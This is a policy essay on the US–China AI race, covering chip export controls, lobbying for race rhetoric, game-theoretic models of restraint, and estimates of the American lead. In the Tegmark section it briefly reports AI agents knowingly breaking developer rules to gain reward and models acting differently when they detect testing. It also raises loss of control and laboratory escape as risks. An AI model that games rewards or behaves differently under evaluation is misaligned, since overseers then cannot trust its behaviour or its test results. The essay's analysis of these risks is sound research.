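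David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack is everything from chips to applications. Such a victory would resemble Microsoft's in office software more than the end of the Cold War, because foreign governments would keep their political systems but depend on American suppliers. Bessent added a political element in May when he said of AI rules that Washington would put in "U.S. values on this, and then roll those out to the world", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, expressed the corresponding fear about China on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, saying that if it dominated the stack, it would embed models "with CCP characteristics" in other countries' systems.

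Under Amodei's plan, allies would help run the coalition and adopt limits on repression at home. The United States asks less of its partners and promises them less. A Gulf monarchy can join Pax Silica without changing how it is governed, and members get no vote on American export rules, even if they are democracies. Less than a year after Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need licenses for advanced American chips.

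The two plans differ most over selling chips to China. Amodei sees chips as the coalition's main advantage and thinks selling them would throw that advantage away. Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a stronger incentive to make its own. Nvidia, which designs the chips, agrees with Sacks and says America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world."

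### Selling chips to the rival

The Trump administration has acted on both views. In April 2025 it stopped exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Three months later it let them resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On December 8 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, and a rule of January 13, 2026 put this into effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the rule was meant to strengthen national security.

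The January rule required sellers to show that exports would not leave American customers short, that Chinese buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). China could receive at most half as many of the chips as American buyers, Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported. The US government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

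The H200 sales to China dismayed many who wanted America to win the race. Trump's former adviser Matt Pottinger told a House hearing that the sales were a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review such sales, as it does arms sales, and ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The vote was 42 to 2, and by July a version of the bill was part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Forkast.

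By May the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports these figures from licensing records that the same House committee released in November. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

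The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had held back approval for large-scale imports. At least part of the barrier to sales in late 2026 therefore came from China.

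In the same week, Washington changed direction with its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies through data centers in other countries. The press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. That is an odd thing for BIS to announce about its own regulation, and it suggests the White House wanted tighter control of the bureau. According to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal thought a scandal at Nvidia had influenced the change, after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned over allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang had lobbied Trump for months to allow the H200 sales.

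Whether the sales contradict the slogan depends on what winning means. If it means that the world runs on American technology, a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips is a small success. But if falling behind in AI is irreversible, as Brose fears, it is reckless to sell a rival hundreds of thousands of the chips it needs to catch up. Selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell is a compromise that comes close to the sliding scale Sullivan rejected in 2022, since it aims to keep China a generation behind rather than as far behind as possible.

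The policy is inconsistent on models as well as chips. In the summer of 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's two best models off the market for weeks, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from the framework it applied to American ones. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese models therefore faced far fewer restrictions in the United States than American models did. The government had security reasons for holding back the American models, but it would have found them hard to accept if it believed that any delay could be fatal.

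### Who promoted the story of a race

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, investigated how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. The article draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric. It concludes that companies have used the story for years to win contracts and resist regulation:

- Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
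- Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."
- A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI."
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

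Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2017, when he told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic calling for strict chip controls and Nvidia for selling more chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If the race can be used to justify both tightening and loosening the controls, it gives little reason to choose one over the other, and each proposal needs its own justification.

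However, self-interest does not make a story false. Arms makers profited from fear of the Soviet Union, which did have thousands of nuclear missiles. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, and several of the strongest proponents do not sell AI. Kahl is an academic, and Pottinger argued against sales that would have enriched America's most important chip company. The investigation also provides more evidence of what the companies said than of how much difference it made. Officials had China's 2017 plan to worry about before most of this lobbying began. Anthropic and Nvidia also gave conflicting advice, so a government that merely followed industry would have had to choose between them.

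Transformer separately argues that Beijing is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy and is not racing for superintelligence at all. If right, this argument would be much more damaging to the policy, but lobbying records cannot settle it because it depends on what China is doing.

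## The case against declaring such an aim

Most of the critics' objections to a bid for dominance concern what the racers are trying to build, so they would also apply to a secret race. The objection to announcing the bid is narrower, and its strength depends on how dangerous the race is.

### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. His argument against the entente strategy runs like this:

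1. Amodei's call for the coalition to scale quickly is a call to race for AGI.
2. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to get there first.
3. People are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. The first side to build it will therefore probably lose control of it, and the machines would endanger the other side just as much.

The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race", in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line."

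The argument depends most on its third step. Tegmark observed that the predicted arrival of AGI had moved much closer, while aligning AI, which means giving it goals that serve people's interests, had proved harder than many researchers expected. He thought companies were mostly training models not to say bad things, rather than training them not to want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and believed research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

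Two years later, Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke their developers' rules in pursuit of reward. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Tegmark was right that the problem would still be unsolved, but his argument also depends on it staying unsolved until AGI arrives, which incidents with today's models cannot establish.

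Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. National regulators would set safety standards, and developers would have to prove, with numbers, that their products met them. Jet engine makers already have to quantify how often their engines fail, currently less than 0.0001% per hour, and regulators ask for a similar figure on reactor meltdowns. AGI would have to wait until someone could offer a comparable guarantee. The rules would cover developing AGI as well as selling it, as existing rules do for biological research that could start a pandemic.

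This plan could start without a treaty. Tegmark reasoned that neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party would want a domestic company to build something that could remove it from power. Each would adopt standards out of self-interest, and the two could then align their rules and press other countries to follow.

Several commenters on the post thought Tegmark had relied too heavily on self-interest. One pointed out that leaders might accept some chance of losing control if the alternative was rule by the other side. A government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Restraint would then require each side to trust that the other was applying its standards everywhere, which takes the kind of agreement he hoped to do without. Otherwise, both sides would have to be convinced that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable,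 which was the point in dispute.

Others questioned the idea of tool AI. Tegmark defines it as AI that people can control, so telling governments to build only tool AI comes close to telling them to build AI safely. This advice is easy to apply to a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but much harder to apply to a general assistant, which customers most want to buy and which could help someone build an uncontrollable system. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow limited ones. Another commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to bring dangerous systems within reach of small data centers, and then of home computers, within about ten years, so governments would have to police smaller and smaller machines.

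Warnings about the dangers of AGI may not slow the race, because some developers believe they can build it in a sealed laboratory and study it there before deciding whether to use it. The more dangerous they think it is, the more they will want to examine it before an enemy has it. Warnings would discourage them only if they also expected the system to escape from the laboratory.

If loss of control is nearly certain, Tegmark is right that nobody should race, whatever the rival does. At a 10% or 20% risk, the right choice depends on what the rival is likely to do, and his essay barely addresses that case.

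### Whether the plan's premises defeat it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. The title refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a program in November 2024. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that anyone who believes both premises should expect a race to fail in one of three ways.

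The first danger is war. A rival that understood the significance of superintelligence would try to steal the technology or, failing that, might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none helps the racer. The rival might not recognize that significance, but then it is not racing and there is no one to beat. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centers and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, which implies a race so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

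The second is loss of control. A machine able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the machine improved too fast for other states to keep up, and that speed would leave its developers very little time to adapt their methods of control.

The third risk is the end of democracy in the winning country. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as soldiers should when given illegal orders. Working out how to build such a system would take time and public debate, which a secret race doesn't allow.

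The premises imply, almost by definition, that losing control would have severe consequences, but it is less clear how likely they make that loss. A country might gain a decisive advantage from a set of specialized systems, such as one that tracks submarines and another that intercepts missiles, without building any that act on their own. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive system would probably have to be autonomous, which is plausible, but the premises do not require it.

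The danger to democracy is not a decisive objection either. It makes an American victory less valuable, but supporters can answer that a democracy that might lose its freedom is still a better winner than a dictatorship. They would need to show that the difference is large enough to justify the other risks.

The paper's own example shows the largest gap in its argument. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. These two beliefs can therefore lead a rational government to race. Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could lower the second risk. If inspections cut it from 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back.

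The argument succeeds against anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower every rival and also considers the dangers of developing it minor. It does not apply to the more modest aim of staying ahead, and Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Amodei's plan falls between the two because its goal is military superiority great enough to make rivals give up competing.

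### What a vow to race can change

None of this yet shows that the announcement does harm. A simple game with two players can. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is how well the United States does, and the second is how well China does:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
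| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does best if both hold back and worst if it alone holds back. A side that races alone wins, but it does less well than if both had held back, because it also endangers itself.

Let *p* be China's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. China's expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, if it races, so holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. Suppose China's estimate starts at 60%, where holding back yields 2.4 and racing 2.2. Then an American president vows to win the race, and the estimate drops to 40%. Holding back now yields 1.6 and racing 1.8, so China races. The United States sees this and races too. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 4, and each can cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right to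 race.

A government's vow to win does more damage if the government also announces how it will use its lead. Suppose China concludes that coming second means living under terms set in Washington, and the value to China of holding back while the United States does not falls from 0 to −2. China would then have to be 75% sure of American restraint before holding back. Talk of an "eternal 1991" could therefore make China less willing to hold back even if it left China's estimate of American intentions unchanged.

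If a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than the 4*p* from holding back. China then races even if it is certain that the United States will not, so the vow does not change its choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The first version is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. The critics' argument against the announcement depends on the real situation resembling a stag hunt, while officials who say China will race regardless are describing a prisoner's dilemma.

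What separates the two games is whether a country gains by racing against a rival that holds back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, derive a condition for this. Let *A* be the value of building AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. If one country is careful and the other hurries, the careful one has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. Hurrying brings an expected cost *c*, which falls on both. Racing against a careful rival pays only if

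(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

A country's gain from hurrying is the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that hurries. Hurrying against a careful rival then raises a country's chance from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 3. If the expected harm from the shared danger is below 3, both countries race and no promise to hold back is believable. If it is above 3, restraint can last as long as each country expects the other to hold back.

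The more strongly someone believes that the winner takes everything, the less they need to worry about declaring the aim of a lead in AI, because everyone will race anyway. The declaration matters more to someone who fears losing control of AI. Amodei believes in both a very large prize and a serious danger, so the case against his rhetoric depends on which is bigger.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for mutual restraint to be stable. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI allows no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but with AGI, Ash wrote, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." He concluded that only someone who put the risk of catastrophe well above 50% should want both sides to stop. The essay shows that the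 threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If it would be *k* times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Ash's 50% is right only if *k* is 1. If *k* is 9, the threshold is 10%, and if *k* is 99, it is 1%. Amodei has publicly put the danger at 10% or more.

One commenter on the essay doubted that leaders weigh things this way. A ruler who expects superintelligence to cure aging might value winning almost as much as he fears extinction, which would bring the threshold back toward 50%.

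The range in which trust matters could be wide. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask when a state would choose to pause. For two evenly matched rivals, a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
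- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does what it expects the other to do.
- Above that, each pauses even if the other races.

A vow can change a rival's decision only in the middle range. The model's results are less encouraging when one state is ahead, because under some conditions the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

These payoffs are leaders' perceptions, so Americans cannot tell from their own estimate of the danger whether an American vow would provoke China. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, but much of their evidence consists of open letters and polls of Americans, and the leaders who would need to share that fear are in Beijing.

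A vow can also provoke China to race only if it changes what China expects the United States to do. If China already thought there was only a 30% chance of American restraint, it would race with or without the vow. If it began at 95%, one vow might not be enough to bring its estimate below half. China would also look at American conduct, and Rendall and colleagues observe that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls does not look like consistent racing.

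Restraint also needs less trust when the gap between the good and bad outcomes is wide. Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual race at 1. Their table gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to the rival that races. This seems to be a mistake, because restraint would then be best whatever the rival did, and trust would not matter. If the two numbers are swapped, a country should hold back when there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Even inspections that are far from perfect could then be enough.

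Restraint may become harder to sustain over time. In a many-round version of the RAND game, Abraham and colleagues find that ordinary profits from careful development can keep both sides cautious while AGI seems far off. Those profits count for less as AGI gets closer. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up on the way to AGI, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

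In every version that Abraham and colleagues study, a country that expects its rival to race will race too. A government therefore cannot safely hold back merely in the hope that its rival will do the same, which is the supporters' best reply. But for the same reason, a government that wants restraint should avoid convincing its rival that it has ruled restraint out. It could announce a conditional policy, for example that it will hold back as long as inspectors find that the other side is doing so. Such a promise reveals no weakness and leaves the rival a reason to stop.

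### Who would control the lead

Supporters of a democratic lead assume that the people who hold it will remain accountable. Events in the United States in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption, before anyone had a decisive advantage.

Anthropic had supplied AI to the American armed forces since June 2024 and describes itself as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In early 2026, while negotiating a contract with the Pentagon, it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human oversight. The talks broke down, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*, a statement for an advocacy group, Rocco called the designation unprecedented and warned that it could stop military contractors from doing any business with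 Anthropic. President Trump announced that the government would remove the company from all federal systems.

Anthropic called the designation legally unsound, promised to fight it in court and said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The two uses it refused are close to the ones Amodei wants democracies to give up. The government that would lead his coalition would not accept those limits from a supplier.

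The dispute supports the critics, but only with qualifications. An American company could defy the military in public, have an outside group take its side, and expect a court to hear its case, while a Chinese company would have far less room to do so. There is also a democratic argument against letting a private firm decide how an elected government defends the country. Anthropic accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said it objected only to the two broad uses. But if we can't rely on either a company's contract or the government's own restraint, the limits have to be in law.

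The second episode began on June 12, 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Access returned on July 1, after Anthropic added safeguards. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks making sure one of the models, Fable, had "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick was using the AI research term "alignment" to mean agreement with one government.

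Someone worried about dangerous AI could welcome the order, because it showed that a democratic government can stop a leading company within a day. The blocking power that Amodei proposed that same month, as Ryan describes it, would rely on independent testers and a list of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The June order followed no such public procedure. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to withdraw the order.

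The episode shows how conditional allies' access would be. "Foreign nationals" covers people from Japan and Britain as well as China. A country that had given up building its own AI in return for a share of the coalition's could have lost that share overnight, without a vote on the decision.

Rendall and colleagues go further and warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. They also note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Both episodes fall well short of dictatorship, but they show that the executive branch would decide much of how the country used its lead, and that the choice would depend on who held office.

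### Whether a club of democracies may set rules for everyone

Even a trustworthy coalition might lack the standing to govern risks that fall on the whole world. Jordan Ryan makes this objection for the Toda Peace Institute and thinks Amodei's international proposals fail for two reasons. Outsiders would have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. The coalition also could not inspect laboratories in the countries it excluded, which may be where the danger is, and an engineered virus could spread from there to member countries.

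Ryan notes that Amodei compares AI with nuclear weapons but leaves out the institutions that the nuclear age produced. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors dealt with rivals as well as friends. He also finds that the plan barely includes developing countries except as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefenses leave many of them badly exposed. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on ways to verify compliance with AI rules, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. He also wants a body broader than any one coalition to have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

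The nuclear precedent supports this proposal less than Ryan suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership, but it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members agree not to acquire them. Broad institutions can also fail. Ryan recalls that countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that work on verification should start early, but a supporter of the coalition could conclude that a few willing countries should start without waiting for everyone else.

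Amodei answers that any country meeting the coalition's standards could eventually join. That deals with part of the objection, because no country would be shut out for good, but it gives latecomers no say in standards the founders have already written. Inspection is a harder problem. The coalition would most need to inspect China's laboratories, and China is unlikely to open them to a group that has promised to contain and outcompete governments like its own.

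## How large the lead is and whether it can last

Both versions of the strategy need a lead large enough to use. Anthropic's target is 12 to 24 months. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from differences in what each measurement counts.

### Three months or eight

The newest estimate of the lead is three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

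The measured lag depends on the dates used. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the count rises by one each day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting to that date would make the lag 52 days. Raschka also compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give nearly the same result because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. But Anthropic noticed in May that Chinese labs seemed to be starting to keep their best models closed, and a strong closed Chinese model would make the real gap between the countries smaller.

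Other general estimates of the lead are longer. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, a difference in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to a model OpenAI had released the previous December.

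The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the secret tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached the estimate in the title by comparing scores on a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured four to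 seven months earlier in the year, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A single number can hide large differences between skills. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. About a week later, a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the newest models at cyberattacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The gap may also be wider in ordinary office work than the indexes suggest. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analyzing data and designing graphics. Mantell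 and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the best closed models did well on them.

All of these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed results for some of them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On Anthropic's capability index, Fable 5.1 scores 174.6, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as Fable 5.1, as Raschka's index implies, it is about 5 points behind Anthropic's best public model and 12 behind its best private one. Moonshot and its Chinese competitors may also have better private models, but nobody outside the companies knows how good they are.

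### Turning chips into months

Anthropic's hope of a much longer lead depends on compute. According to an analysis of chipmakers' plans cited in its May paper, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

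These are forecasts, and the Huawei figures compare one Chinese supplier with one American supplier. Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented, so they are better off than the 4% implies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That ratio of about seven to one leaves out what Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

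A short calculation converts such ratios into months. Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose it grows by a factor *g* every year in both countries, and the leader has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has multiplied its own compute by *R*, which takes

months = 12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

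If algorithms improve sixfold a year, and better hardware and higher spending multiply that by four, *g* is 24. An elevenfold advantage then gives a lead of about nine months. Epoch AI's seven-to-one ratio gives a little over seven months, near the upper end of the measured gaps. A 12-month lead requires a 24-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead requires a 576-fold one. So the elevenfold advantage that Anthropic cites would not, by itself, produce even the 12-month lead at the bottom of its target range.

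Each time China doubles its compute relative to America's, it shortens the American lead by only 2.6 months, and each time Washington halves that ratio, the lead grows by the same amount. To extend a three-month lead to 12 months through chips alone, the United States would have to multiply its relative compute advantage by almost 11.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Patel and Han (2026) studied algorithmic progress in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or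 a little under twofold a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Value of an elevenfold advantage | Advantage needed for 12 months | Advantage needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-fold (algorithms 6, hardware and spending 4) | 9 months | 24-fold | 576-fold |
| 15-fold (algorithms 6, hardware 2.5) | 11 months | 15-fold | 225-fold |
| 7.5-fold (algorithms 1.9, hardware and spending 4) | 14 months | 7.5-fold | 56-fold |

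Slower growth helps the leader because the follower needs more time to make up the same ratio. But the bottom row is probably too favorable to the United States. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements that do little in small runs help a great deal in large ones. Algorithms may therefore have improved much faster at the frontier.

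Because a lab with less compute gets less out of a given algorithm, the formula may understate the value of a compute advantage. It also assumes that both countries know the same algorithms and that each uses all its chips on one model. But several American companies divide the country's chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. The Chinese government could offset part of the American lead in total chips by concentrating China's chips in one lab, though this would leave other Chinese labs short of them.

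*g* does not stay constant either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. When growth speeds up, a lead may shrink in months while the leader's models stay just as far ahead in ability. If effective compute grew 576-fold a year instead of 24-fold, for example, an elevenfold advantage would amount to a lead of only four and a half months.

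### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese models

Anthropic says the chip controls have been "incredibly successful". Its best evidence comes from Chinese companies. Executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge". According to American officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, which it would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips were good enough.

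The shortage also affects customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the controls, since demand can exceed an American company's capacity too.

The performance of Chinese models gives less support to Anthropic's claim. Four years after the first broad controls, Chinese labs are only months behind, and the British institute saw the gap in cybersecurity narrow. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Without the controls, China might have had a third as much compute as the United States, instead of about a seventh. With *g* at 24, its models would then be about four months behind instead of seven, so the controls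 would have added roughly three months to the American lead. The one-third is a guess, but the controls could have added a year only if China would have had far more compute without them than it has now.

Anthropic thinks the gap is narrow only because Chinese labs obtain chips and model outputs that they should not have. This may be true, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can attribute any Chinese success to a remaining loophole. The November rule on renting chips abroad offers a better test, because it closes one of the largest loopholes on a known date. If Anthropic is right, the gap should start to widen during 2027, once models trained under the rule begin to appear.

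### What erodes a lead

Smuggled and rented chips give the follower more compute, but under the formula a Chinese lab that doubled its supply this way would gain less than three months.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could help Chinese labs narrow the lead because it saves compute. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic said Chinese labs use it to avoid building their own systems for producing training data. But distillation works best for catching up, because it requires a model that is already better, and the new model learns mainly what appears in that model's outputs. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other work. American models often refuse to write working attacks, so they provide few examples to copy.

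A company can defend itself by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic has with its November model. But it then gives up sales that would have paid for more chips, and it denies the model to the allies and businesses that were supposed to benefit from the lead.

Published research helps followers, and export rules don't cover it. Patel and Han were able to reconstruct six years of progress from recipes and datasets that anyone can download, and a lab in Beijing could do the same. The leading companies now publish much less about their methods. When METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined how fast Anthropic's research was moving, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying the details could speed up other developers. Such secrecy protects a lead only until employees take what they know to other companies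 or spies steal it.

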